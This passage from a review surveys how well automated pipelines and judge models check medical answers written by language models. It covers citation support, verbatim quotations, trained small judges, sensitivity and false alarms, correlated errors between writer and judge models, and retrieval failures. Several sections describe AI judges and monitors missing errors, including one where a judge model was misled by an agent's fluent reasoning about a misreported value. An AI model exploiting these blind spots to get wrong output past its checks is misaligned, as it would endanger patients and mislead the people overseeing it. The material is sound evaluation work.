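Wang and colleagues found a case in which well-supported statements did not come with right answers. They measured *citation recall*, the share of statements that the citations together fully support, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that support at least part of the statement they are attached to. They had a small open model, Llama 3 8B, answer yes-or-no biomedical questions with and without retrieved passages in its prompt. In both conditions, the same search engine attached citations to each statement afterwards.

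| | Without retrieved passages | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no answers | 71.4% | 82.9% |
| Citation recall | 59.1% | 49.0% |
| Citation precision | 52.9% | 42.8% |

Retrieval made the answers more accurate but their citations worse, so an evaluator who ranked the two systems by citation support alone would have picked the one that was wrong more often. Wang and colleagues explain that a citation can support a statement that is irrelevant to the question or that the model made up, because the measures only test whether some document backs the statement. They propose requiring a correct answer before comparing citations.

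### From a quotation to full support

SourceCheckup accepts a source if support for the claim appears anywhere in it. A doctor with three minutes between patients can't read a whole guideline chapter to find the supporting sentence, so Zhang and colleagues asked for every claim to come with a word-for-word quotation that is enough, on its own, to confirm it.

Their September 2026 study used four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. They had a model write three questions from each of 74 guideline sections, 222 in all. One of the three asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a decision with a patient. For each question, a single search picked the guideline sections that all fourteen models received. This search found the section the question was written from about 92% of the time. The models had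 to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a quotation to every claim.

The first filter removed claims without a citation directly after them, and the second removed those without at least one quotation that passed the string match. A judge model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) then read each remaining claim with its quotations and decided whether the quotations supported all, part or none of the claim, or contradicted it. Each percentage in the table is a share of all the claims that the answering model made. The last column gives the result of a further search, described below.

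| Model | Has a citation | Has a matching quotation | Quotations support the whole claim | After searching the sections again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

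The three weakest models each lost more than 40% of their claims before the judge read anything, and some of that loss was due to where the citations were placed. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end, so only 49.6% of its claims had one directly after them. When Zhang and colleagues let a citation cover up to five preceding claims, the figure rose to 86.3%.

Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For example, it claimed that a pregnant patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation included the drug, dose and purpose but not the 12 weeks, so a reader would have had to open the guideline to confirm when to start.

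The timing might still have been in the guideline, in a sentence the model read but didn't quote. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by having the judge model search the same sections again for text that supported the whole claim. A program then confirmed that the text it copied appeared in those sections. The search found support for 316 more of Opus 5's claims, which raised the share of its claims that were supported from 37.1% to 85.1%. So most of the failures were incomplete quotations rather than false claims.

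Here is what became of the 98 claims (out of 658) that remained:

- 13 never had a matching quotation.
- 2 had quotations that supported none of the claim.
- For 29, the new search found nothing suitable.
- 54 overstated what the quotation said.

The 54 overstatements deserve the most attention. They are a small share of Opus 5's claims, but such errors can turn optional treatment into standard treatment, and the second search did not apply to them. In 40, Opus 5 made a recommendation stronger or more certain, for example by changing "may consider" to "should". In nine it widened the group of patients, and in five it turned an association into a cause.

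Across all fourteen models, the judge found outright contradiction in only 2 of the 7,049 claims with matching quotations. It could have missed contradictions elsewhere in the sources, because it saw only the question, the claim and the quotations the model had chosen. A model that has misunderstood a guideline will seldom quote the sentence that proves it wrong. The task was also made easier by drawing every question from a passage that answered it.

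### How solid are those percentages?

Two of the study's authors labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the claims and the other on 89%, about as often as they agreed with each other (91%). Where they disagreed with the judge, its verdict was the harsher one. They accepted all 30 of the claims it had rated "fully supported", but thought that four or five of the 30 it had rated "partially supported" were fully supported. This is partly because the judge was instructed to choose the harsher verdict when uncertain. The second search relied on the same model but had no such human check.

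The totals depend on which model is the judge. When Grok 4.3 replaced DeepSeek, the share of claims rated fully supported, among those with a matching quotation, fell from 37.8% to 29.6% for Opus 5 and from 76.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 still scored much higher than Opus 5.

The wording of the request mattered even more for Opus 5. The original prompt asked for a "short" quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for one that supported every point in the claim, Opus 5's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to 88.2%. The quotations were about a quarter longer on average. Repeating the original test also changed the scores. In two further runs, Opus 5 got 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 got 81.3% and 78.5%.

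Part of the difference comes from Opus 5 writing longer claims, which give a quotation more to cover. Just over half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. Length doesn't explain all of the difference, because even among claims under 25 words, Opus 5's quotations were complete 59% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

Zhang and colleagues stress that they measured how easily a reader can verify a claim, not whether it is correct, so their results don't show that GPT-5 mini is a better source of medical advice than Opus 5. A checking pipeline that reads only the quotations in the answer would have flagged 401 of Opus 5's 645 quoted claims. Of those flags, 316 would have been false alarms, because the missing support was in text that the model had already read.

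### Small models as judges

SourceCheckup needed 58,000 of these comparisons to test seven models, and a service that answers millions of questions a month would need far more, so the cost of each comparison matters. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two judge models that are small enough to run cheaply, each with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each judge reads a claim and an article, then returns a score from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) with a written explanation.

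Other models generated the training data. For each of a million PubMed articles, GPT-4o mini wrote one claim that the article might support and one that it might refute. A search engine then found ten related articles for each claim, and a panel of larger models voted on whether each article supported it. Pairing claims with articles other than their own trained the judges on realistic cases in which an article is related to a claim but doesn't support it. For example, one article led to the claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than an alternative does, and the search returned another article with the opposite finding.

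After filtering, 1.5 million examples remained. Three people with biomedical training labelled 100 of them, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. The panel of models matched the consensus score exactly in 74 cases, more than any of the annotators had when working alone (54, 57 and 69), though the sample was small.

Jin and colleagues tested the judges on 14,274 pairs from five existing sets of claims. Each pair could receive one of three verdicts: support, contradict or not enough information.

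| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained three-billion-parameter models | 51.1% and 51.5% |
| Med-V1, two versions | 72.8% and 73.2% |
| Much larger models, including GPT-5 | 71.7% to 73.6% |

Training closed nearly the whole gap. This is a better result than the one for the small judge in *VerifAI*, which did well on claims like those in its training data and poorly on claims about COVID-19, because Med-V1 had not trained on any of the five test sets. (About 8% of the articles in the tests had also appeared in its training data, but leaving them out lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.55 percentage points.)

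This is the part of checking that works best, and its accuracy is only 73% partly because of problems with the tests. Jin and colleagues reviewed 200 of the errors and found some where the label was wrong or the model's verdict was also reasonable. For example, one claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the article covered two of them. Med-V1's verdict was "partial agreement", which counted as "support", but the official label was "not enough information". Larger models score about the same as each other, as would be expected if some of the remaining error were in the labels. Jin and colleagues also found real mistakes of knowledge and reasoning, so they don't regard the task as solved.

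The articles in these judges' training data average 271 words, about the length of an abstract. Abstracts usually give a trial's main result and leave out details such as dose adjustments for kidney disease. A judge given only the abstract should answer "not enough information" to a claim about the adjusted dose, even when the full paper supports it.

Judge models that are inexpensive to run can check human writing on the same scale. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 over citations in recent clinical guidelines and reviewed 100 that it had flagged. In a substantial share of these, the cited study did not support the guideline's sentence, and many of those sentences were about treatment effects. If a model copied such a sentence word for word and cited the guideline, its answer would pass both the lookup and the quotation match, and the judge would rate the claim as supported by the guideline.

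## How many errors does a check catch, and how many does it let through?

A judge model does fairly well when it is given the right passage. A whole pipeline also has to split the answer properly and find that passage, so it misses more errors, and published error rates vary widely. The fullest figures for treatment questions come from Vladika and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, who tested their pipeline on 215 questions. These included 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

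### The Munich study

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the answer, split it into claims, judged each claim and rewrote those it judged false. For the cancer questions, it judged each claim using the seven most similar passages retrieved from a database of guidelines on prostate and breast cancer.

The team used 50 prostate cancer questions to choose its prompts, then tested the finished pipeline on 60 new questions about prostate and breast cancer, the 40 tumour-board cases, and 65 neurology questions from an earlier study. Four physicians rated the 60 new questions independently, and a fifth broke ties. A single medically trained scientist, supervised by a radiation oncologist, rated the tumour-board cases, so the figures for the most realistic cases depend largely on one person's judgement.

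| | Tuning set | New cancer questions | Tumour-board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Specificity | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Hallucinations caught | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

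The 78% sensitivity is the least useful number in the table because the team had tuned the prompts on those questions. Adding four worked examples to prompts that had none raised sensitivity on that set from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. On questions not used for tuning, the finished pipeline caught about half of the false claims.

The detection rate of up to 80% for hallucinations in the abstract doesn't match this table because it comes from a different model, Google's MedGemma 27B, on the tuning set. GPT-4o caught between 25% and 50% of hallucinations on the three cancer sets and none in neurology, where the hallucination rate rounded to zero. (The raters counted hallucinations separately from other wrong information.) The cancer percentages are uncertain too, because each is based on roughly four to eight hallucinations, which made up only 1% or 2% of the claims.

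Half of the tumour-board answers improved, a far larger share than in the other sets. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the cases, since no guideline passage contained a ready-made answer and the first drafts therefore left more to fix. The improved answers were not necessarily correct, because the pipeline missed more than half of the false claims in the tumour-board answers.

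Some of the improvement may not require a search. The team also ran the pipeline on AMEGA, an automated test that scores answers against 1,337 criteria taken from guidelines. Checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5. Asking GPT-4o to criticise and revise its own answer instead raised the score to 28.3. This may be because a model revising its answer can add points it had left out, while a pipeline examines only the claims already there. But MedGemma gained more from checking, and three recent Gemini models gained about the same from either method.

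### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 6% of the claims in a model's answers are false. This is roughly what the raters found in the tumour-board cases, where 1% of claims were hallucinations and 5% were other inaccuracies. Now send 1,000 such claims through a pipeline with a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 99%:

- Of the 60 false claims, it flags about 28 and passes 32.
- Of the 940 true claims, it flags about 9 and passes 931.

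So 963 claims pass, and 32 of them are false. A pass lowers the chance that a claim is false from 6% to 3.4%.

A doctor acts on a whole answer, though, and the tumour-board answers averaged 13 claims each. If errors occur independently, the chance that an unchecked answer contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.94¹³, or about 55%. If all 13 claims pass the check, the chance falls to 1 − 0.966¹³, or about 36%.

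Errors probably aren't independent. If they cluster, fewer answers contain an error, but those answers contain more errors each. The 6% may also be too low, because the raters recorded claims with missing information or context as a separate kind of error. A precision of 85% and a specificity of 99% imply that about 11% of the claims were false (rounding allows 6% to 16%). At 11%, about 6.3% of passed claims are false, and the check lowers the chance that a 13-claim answer contains an error only from 78% to 57%.

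Masimov and colleagues measured the same quantity directly in their test on heart-disease guidelines. Their expert reviewed 100 accepted claims, a sample that deliberately included extra doubtful ones. After correcting for that, they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). This is close to the 3.4% calculated from the Munich figures, but the interval is so wide that the match may be luck.

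They also report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure counts only errors the judge was still flagging when the rewriting stopped. Their estimate for accepted claims works out to about 450 wrong claims across the 1,920 answers, or nearly one for every four answers.

### Newer models

Masimov and colleagues' pipeline used GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-4o, to write the answers and the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini to judge them. Only 284 (47%) of the judge's 606 flags were on real errors. In another 235 cases (39%), the guideline agreed with the claim and the judge was wrong.

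A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the team confirmed. This overstates sensitivity, because the list includes only errors that at least one run flagged. Three runs together found 71% to 80% of the errors, for a few extra cents per question. More than half of the errors caught across three runs turned up in only one of them, so a doctor who checks an answer once may get a different result by checking it again.

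Repeating the check also adds false alarms. The team ran each question with four search set-ups. A flag on a claim was right 26% of the time when only one set-up led to it, and 56% when all four did.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge and got worse results. Their main test set contains 540 answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the false statements. The pipeline caught 17% of the marked sentences. (The 25.6% given earlier is for a smaller set that other clinicians had double-checked.) The same pipeline caught 81% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research articles. SciFact claims are short and each comes from a known article, whereas there may be no passage anywhere that settles whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer is true, and the search may miss the passage if there is one.

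As the judge, GPT-5.4 caught exactly the same share of errors at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, despite using eight times as many reasoning tokens. Mistral Small 3, a much smaller model, caught more (34.9%), but apparently often by accident, since its written reasoning was sound for only 64% of claims, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4.

The 46% in Munich and 17% here don't show that GPT-4o is the better judge, because the tests differed. The Munich judge had to choose between "true" and "false", so a claim without good evidence could easily be flagged, while the 17% counts only claims that the judge refuted. The Munich team also wrote its cancer questions from the guidelines in its database. Its raters assessed the pipeline's verdicts, whereas the clinicians behind the other test set marked errors directly in the answers, which is a harder standard for a pipeline to meet.

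### Twenty claims out of twenty

A model can get a perfect score on easier material. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) had two models judge 20 statements about drugs, ten true and ten false. GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists on all 20. OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, agreed on 19, wrongly rejecting the statement that the antihistamine chlorphenamine can relieve allergy symptoms in babies as young as one month.

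The models received no retrieved passages, so this was not a test of a checking pipeline. The statements also covered facts that drug reference books state outright, such as that trifluoperazine is unsafe for people with a particular adrenal tumour. Ten false claims is a very small sample. A judge that catches only three quarters of false claims would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

In the other half of the study, a hypothetical 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin for acne, and thinks she may be pregnant, asks what to do. Isotretinoin can seriously harm a fetus. Early in its answer, GPT-4o advised her to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, but at the end it told her to stop immediately. The pharmacists thought she should stop immediately, without waiting for a test. To check its answer, GPT-4o split it into 13 claims, and it judged all 13 true. When separately prompted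 to look for contradictions, it missed the one between its two instructions on when to stop.

GPT-4o took 42 seconds, while the pharmacists took 18 minutes on average. That speed is an advantage, but a patient who relied on the check would have had no reason to notice the conflicting advice about her most urgent decision.

### Judges that reject correct text

A judge can catch nearly every error by flagging nearly every text. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half with one error each. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged 91% of the texts with an error, but only 55% of the texts it flagged had one. These figures imply that it also flagged about 75% of the correct texts.

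The same calculation gives the false-alarm rates in this table. XiaoYi is a Chinese medical model. In the debate condition, several copies of a model exchange arguments about the text before reaching a verdict.

| Judge | Texts with an error that it flagged | Correct texts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 91% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with three retrieved passages | 87% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with debate | 96% | 84% |
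| XiaoYi alone | 76% | 38% |
| XiaoYi with three retrieved passages | 78% | 31% |
| XiaoYi with debate | 82% | 53% |

Debate found a few more errors but also flagged many more correct texts as wrong, which He and colleagues call "over-criticism". They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because participants add something to the discussion when they propose a new error but not when they agree with the text. Retrieved passages had the opposite effect, but they were unusually relevant because they came from the same publisher as the test texts.

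He and colleagues also conclude that longer reasoning makes over-criticism worse, but their evidence is weak. They made two models reason for longer and measured how well each located the errors. One model's F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.33, and the other's fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

These false-alarm rates would be lower on ordinary text, because the team had removed every text that all seven of its screening models judged correctly, which left the hard ones. Three medical professionals reached an F1 of only 0.75 on the same task, compared with 0.71 for the best model working alone.

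False alarms also do harm when a pipeline rewrites the claims it flags. Masimov and colleagues found 75 distinct correct claims that the judge had refuted, and rewriting introduced errors into 15 of them.

### Which errors get through

Pipelines are best at catching a statement that the evidence flatly contradicts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that AI tools write from recorded consultations. They paired each correct note with a version containing one flaw and asked LLM judges to score both. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on how the judge was set up, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

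Large numerical errors are easy to catch. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working in an electronic health record and planted one fault in each copy, for example by multiplying a potassium dose by ten. Of six judges, only MedGemma, the model that did best in Munich, missed potentially dangerous overdoses, so a medical model isn't a safe choice in general. The hardest fault to detect was a value that the agent had misreported from the record. Judges became worse at detecting it when they could read the agent's reasoning, perhaps because a fluent explanation made the wrong value look right.

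Masimov and colleagues' results suggest that small numerical differences are the main problem. Wrong thresholds, doses and limits made up 25 of the 59 errors that their pipeline caught, and three of the five that their expert found among the claims it accepted. All three were close to the right value. One was a blood-pressure target that left out 130 when the guideline's range included it.

Much the same is true of wrong indications, where a model recommends a drug for a condition it doesn't treat. Both models in Ryan and colleagues' study rejected the statement that sumatriptan, a migraine drug, treats dizziness and drowsiness. Errors are harder to catch when the answer applies the right treatment to slightly too many patients. In the cardiology test, another accepted error extended a rule about who can safely exercise to people with additional gene variants. In such cases, the retrieved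 passage is about the right treatment and disease, and most of its words match the claim.

Judges are much worse at detecting omissions than changed facts. When Fox and colleagues removed a fact from a note instead of changing one, the judges preferred the complete note in only 50% to 63% of pairs, probably because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Different wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation didn't make the judges usable on single notes. Human reviewers seem to have less trouble with omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught them about as often as outright errors.

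Having the model list every fact established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note did help. The better of two versions of this method caught 37% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes. Treatment advice has no transcript to draw such a list from, so someone would first have to decide what a complete answer contains, perhaps using a guideline. In the apixaban example, the list would need to include the lower dose.

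Ghafouri found that checks can also miss skipped steps. In 38 of the faulty records, the agent placed an order without first looking up the laboratory result that the order depended on. The benchmark's automatic grader accepted all 38. A judge that reads only the final answer can't detect the omission either, because the answer is identical whether or not the agent looked up the result.

Faulty links between true statements may be the hardest errors to catch, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The apixaban answer makes such an error when it moves from the standard dose to this patient's dose. Splitting the answer into claims hides the error from a judge that sees one claim at a time. GPT-4o missed a contradiction in the isotretinoin answer even though it was given the whole answer. Neither the Munich team nor Masimov and colleagues counted these errors separately, so their results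 don't show how many got through.

### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

In Munich, GPT-4o judged answers that GPT-4o had written. A model that has wrongly learned from its training data that a drug is safe in pregnancy may write this in an answer and then accept it when judging that answer. A retrieved passage that clearly contradicts the claim should prevent this. But when the passages are vague or irrelevant, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, including the false claim that caused the error.

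This overlap is probably common. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that OpenAI's models were used as judges most often. Where researchers had compared judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot by task. Good average agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, and even if these are few, they may be the ones a second reading was supposed to catch.

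The best evidence that self-checking is weak comes from outside medicine. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured how much more often an answer is right if the judge has accepted it:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and 78% of the answers its judge accepts are correct, the gain is 8 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when the judge was another model from the same family, and largest when the judge was from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

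In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that model judges rank answers from their own model higher than other judges rank the same answers. No physicians ranked the answers, so some of the higher rankings may have been deserved.

Using a judge from another company may help less than it used to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether more recent models could pick the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

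The correlation between their errors, ρ, averaged 0.56. By the usual formula, *n* correlated judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors (a correlation of 0.07), but adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

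How much a second judge helps also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of answers about pancreatic cancer, counts a claim as false only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both label it false. This reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If two judges each had the Munich sensitivity of 46% and specificity of 99%, and their mistakes were independent, requiring both to flag a claim would lower sensitivity to 21%. Accepting a flag from either would raise sensitivity to 71% and lower specificity to 98%. Both rules change these rates less when the judges share more mistakes.

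In a medical study, Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck all 606 flags from GPT-4.1 mini, using the same passages. GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 genuine errors, but also 113 of the 235 flags that GPT-4.1 mini had raised by mistake. Requiring both models to agree would have raised the share of correct flags from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 50 of the genuine errors that GPT-4.1 mini caught.

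They were more hopeful about catching errors that the first judge had accepted, because GPT-5.4, the second judge, rejected three of the five their expert found. But the expert reviewed all 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and only 89 of the 289 that it didn't. Two of those 89 were wrong, which suggests six or seven errors in the full 289. On that estimate, GPT-5.4 would have caught about three errors in ten. It had also written the original answers, so this didn't test a judge from a different model family.

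A program with fixed rules is less likely to share a language model's mistakes. Ghafouri combined the six judges with a program that could read the full health record and checked things like the patient's identity, the dose and whether the agent had looked up the required laboratory result. Together they detected 97% of the planted faults. The rules covered many of the faults Ghafouri had planted, so the figure would probably be lower for errors that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

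## Does the search find the evidence that decides the question?

Whether the apixaban advice is right depends on one line, the rule that gives some older, lighter patients half the usual dose. A judge model that reads this line can reject the advice. If the search instead returns ten passages about the standard dose, even a perfect judge will either approve the advice or lack the evidence to decide. Most of the error rates so far are for whole pipelines, so they don't separate the judge's errors from those caused by the passages it received.

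### Sixteen passages per question

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured the search separately. They used 200 questions, half from patients using an online consultation service and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of statements that a correct answer needs, 1,925 in all. A search engine fetched 16 passages per question from PubMed, guidelines, textbooks, Wikipedia and a collection of teaching articles. Eighteen medical experts compared every passage with every statement on its question's list, as part of the 80,502 annotations they made.

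The experts counted a passage as relevant only if it supported at least part of one needed statement, so being on the right topic was not enough.

| | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Needed statements that the passages supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

A judge limited to these passages could mark only about a third of the statements a correct answer needs as "supported". Kim and colleagues attribute the worse result for exam-style questions to the long case histories in them, which can lead a search to match incidental details. Doctors' questions about real patients often include long case histories too.

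The problem is probably smaller for a checking pipeline than these figures suggest, because a pipeline searches for one claim at a time. For the exam-style questions, GPT-4o chose which statements were needed, and some of those statements may be reasoning about the case that no reference work would contain.

The retrieved passages also made GPT-4o's answers less accurate. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered every question with and without the passages. With them, GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per answer, and the share of its answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%.

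In one case, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, then called it abnormal after reading a retrieved passage that gave an upper limit of 25. That limit did not apply to the question, and a judge reading the same passage might well have rejected a correct claim. Another search, on whether poison ivy is contagious, returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy.

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies together. They trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages, and they searched again with the model's own first answer as the query. By the filter's reckoning, the new queries raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%. The table shows the gain in accuracy over answering without any search, on five sets of exam questions:

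| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | +12.0 points | +3.4 points |
| MedQA | +9.0 | none |
| MedXpertQA | +8.2 | +6.6 |
| MMLU (medical questions) | +6.2 | none |
| MMLU-Pro (medical questions) | +1.1 (not significant) | none |

These results are the best from six settings for the number of passages, so they slightly overstate performance. GPT-4o gained nothing from searching on three tests, but it already scored 86% to 93% on those without it. Replacing the search engine with BM25 or a newer embedding model didn't reliably help.

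Neither remedy can be used safely in a checking pipeline without changes. The trained filter kept only 66% of the relevant passages, so it could discard the one that mattered. GPT-4o, used as a filter without training, kept 32%. A query made from a wrong answer will tend to find text that supports that answer.

### Do current chatbots search better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and a fixed search engine are dated. Current chatbots write their own queries and can search several times before answering. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, tested three of them against 20 new reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. They put each review's question to each chatbot as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, four times each, and asked for the relevant individual studies. They counted how many of the studies in the Cochrane review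 appeared in the answer.

GPT-5.5 found 63% of the studies on average, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17%. Much of the difference came from how many studies each model named, which was about 16 per answer for GPT-5.5 and about four for Gemini. The models also found more of the studies when the same question came from a "researcher" (43%) than from a "patient" (36%).

Even when asked repeatedly, the chatbots missed 114 of the 442 studies. The 240 answers from GPT-5.5 together contained 303 studies, and adding 480 answers from the other two chatbots brought the total to 328, or 74%. The missing studies tended to be smaller, with a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for the ones the chatbots found. Each doubling in size raised a study's odds of appearing by 50%.

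A check doesn't always need every trial. If a large trial has settled whether a drug prevents strokes, missing a small one makes little difference. But there may be only small trials for a rare disease, or for a question such as how a drug affects people on dialysis. Liu and colleagues also told the chatbots not to use reviews. In ordinary use, a chatbot could have found the Cochrane review and relied on the review's search, so these results matter most for questions without a recent review.

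Specialised research agents run longer searches, with mixed results. *TaxoBench* (2026), which isn't about medicine, compares the papers an agent finds with those experts cited in published surveys. It reports that the best agent found 21% of the cited papers, and the best of three newer agents found 25%.

*DeepEvidence* (2026) describes a biomedical agent that follows citations between reviews and trials and uses databases of drugs and diseases. Its developers tested whether it could spot new trials that make existing evidence out of date. It caught 90% of these cases, while language models with an ordinary PubMed search caught 10%. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, so the test may have had as few as 20 cases, but the difference is large even for so few.

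### Poor search or poor judgement?

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, separated the two by giving the same judges a claim alone, then the claim with abstracts from a PubMed search, then the claim with the reference evidence that came with the test. The test set, part of the CARE-XAI collection, has 1,752 health claims from five older collections. Each claim is supported, contradicted or "unaddressed" (the evidence doesn't settle it).

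The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The language models in this comparison gave a verdict without writing any explanation.

| Judge | Claim alone | With retrieved abstracts | With reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |
| Small classifiers trained on such claims | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |

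Random guessing would score about 0.32 on this test, so the language models did barely better than chance without evidence. The search raised their score by 0.012, while the reference evidence raised it by 0.317. This shows that the models could use good evidence when they had it, but that the search seldom supplied it.

Even a perfect search would not make the check fully reliable. When given the reference evidence, the language models still scored 0.35 below a full score. The true shortfall could be larger, because some of the reference evidence comes from fact-checking articles, which may be easier to judge from than a trial report.

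Deka and Singh also devised a measure of how much of the available benefit a search recovers. It uses the probability that a judge gives to the correct verdict under each of the three inputs. For one claim,

recovered benefit = (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₐ) ÷ (*p*ₑ − *p*ₐ)

where *p*ₐ is the probability with the claim alone, *p*ᵣ with the retrieved abstracts and *p*ₑ with the reference evidence. Suppose these are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80. The reference evidence raised the probability by 0.40 and the search raised it by 0.10, so the search recovered a quarter of the benefit. If the abstracts had lowered the probability to 0.30, the result would be −0.25.

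The calculation includes only claims for which the reference evidence helped, because the others have no benefit to recover. It limits each result to between −1 and 1 so that a claim with a tiny benefit can't dominate the average, and adds a very small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

The average was negative for all three classifiers, between −0.11 and −0.20. BioBERT, the best of them, went from a right verdict to a wrong one on 28% of claims when it received the abstracts, and from wrong to right on 13.5%. The average hides large differences between the five collections:

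| Collection | Benefit recovered (classifiers) | Language models, claim alone | Language models, retrieved abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.68 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 0.44 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthVer | −0.03 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | −0.22 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | −0.38 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

The claims in PubMedQA and SciFact come from research articles, which is what PubMed holds, but many in PUBHEALTH come from news stories and rumours. One PUBHEALTH claim blamed a train crash involving members of Congress on a "Deep State" plot. A language model correctly labelled it contradicted, then changed the label to "unaddressed" when given PubMed abstracts. In HealthVer, abstracts about high blood pressure and COVID-19 were related to a claim but didn't answer it, and they led the same model to label the claim supported when the evidence didn't settle it.

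In HealthFC, the abstracts made the classifiers perform worse but helped the language models. The benefit therefore depends on the model judging the evidence as well as on the search, so the measure does not reflect the quality of the search alone.

Treatment advice probably contains both kinds of claim. PubMed is a good place to check whether apixaban prevents strokes, because researchers have published trials on that question. A rule about when to halve the dose is more likely to be in the prescribing information or a guideline, so a search limited to PubMed abstracts may return several trials of the drug but not the dosing rule.

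One remedy is to match the source to the claim. In a simulation, Deka and Singh used PubMed only for the collections where their measure was positive. This raised the language models' score from 0.343 to 0.381. They picked those collections using results from the same test, so a working system would probably gain less.

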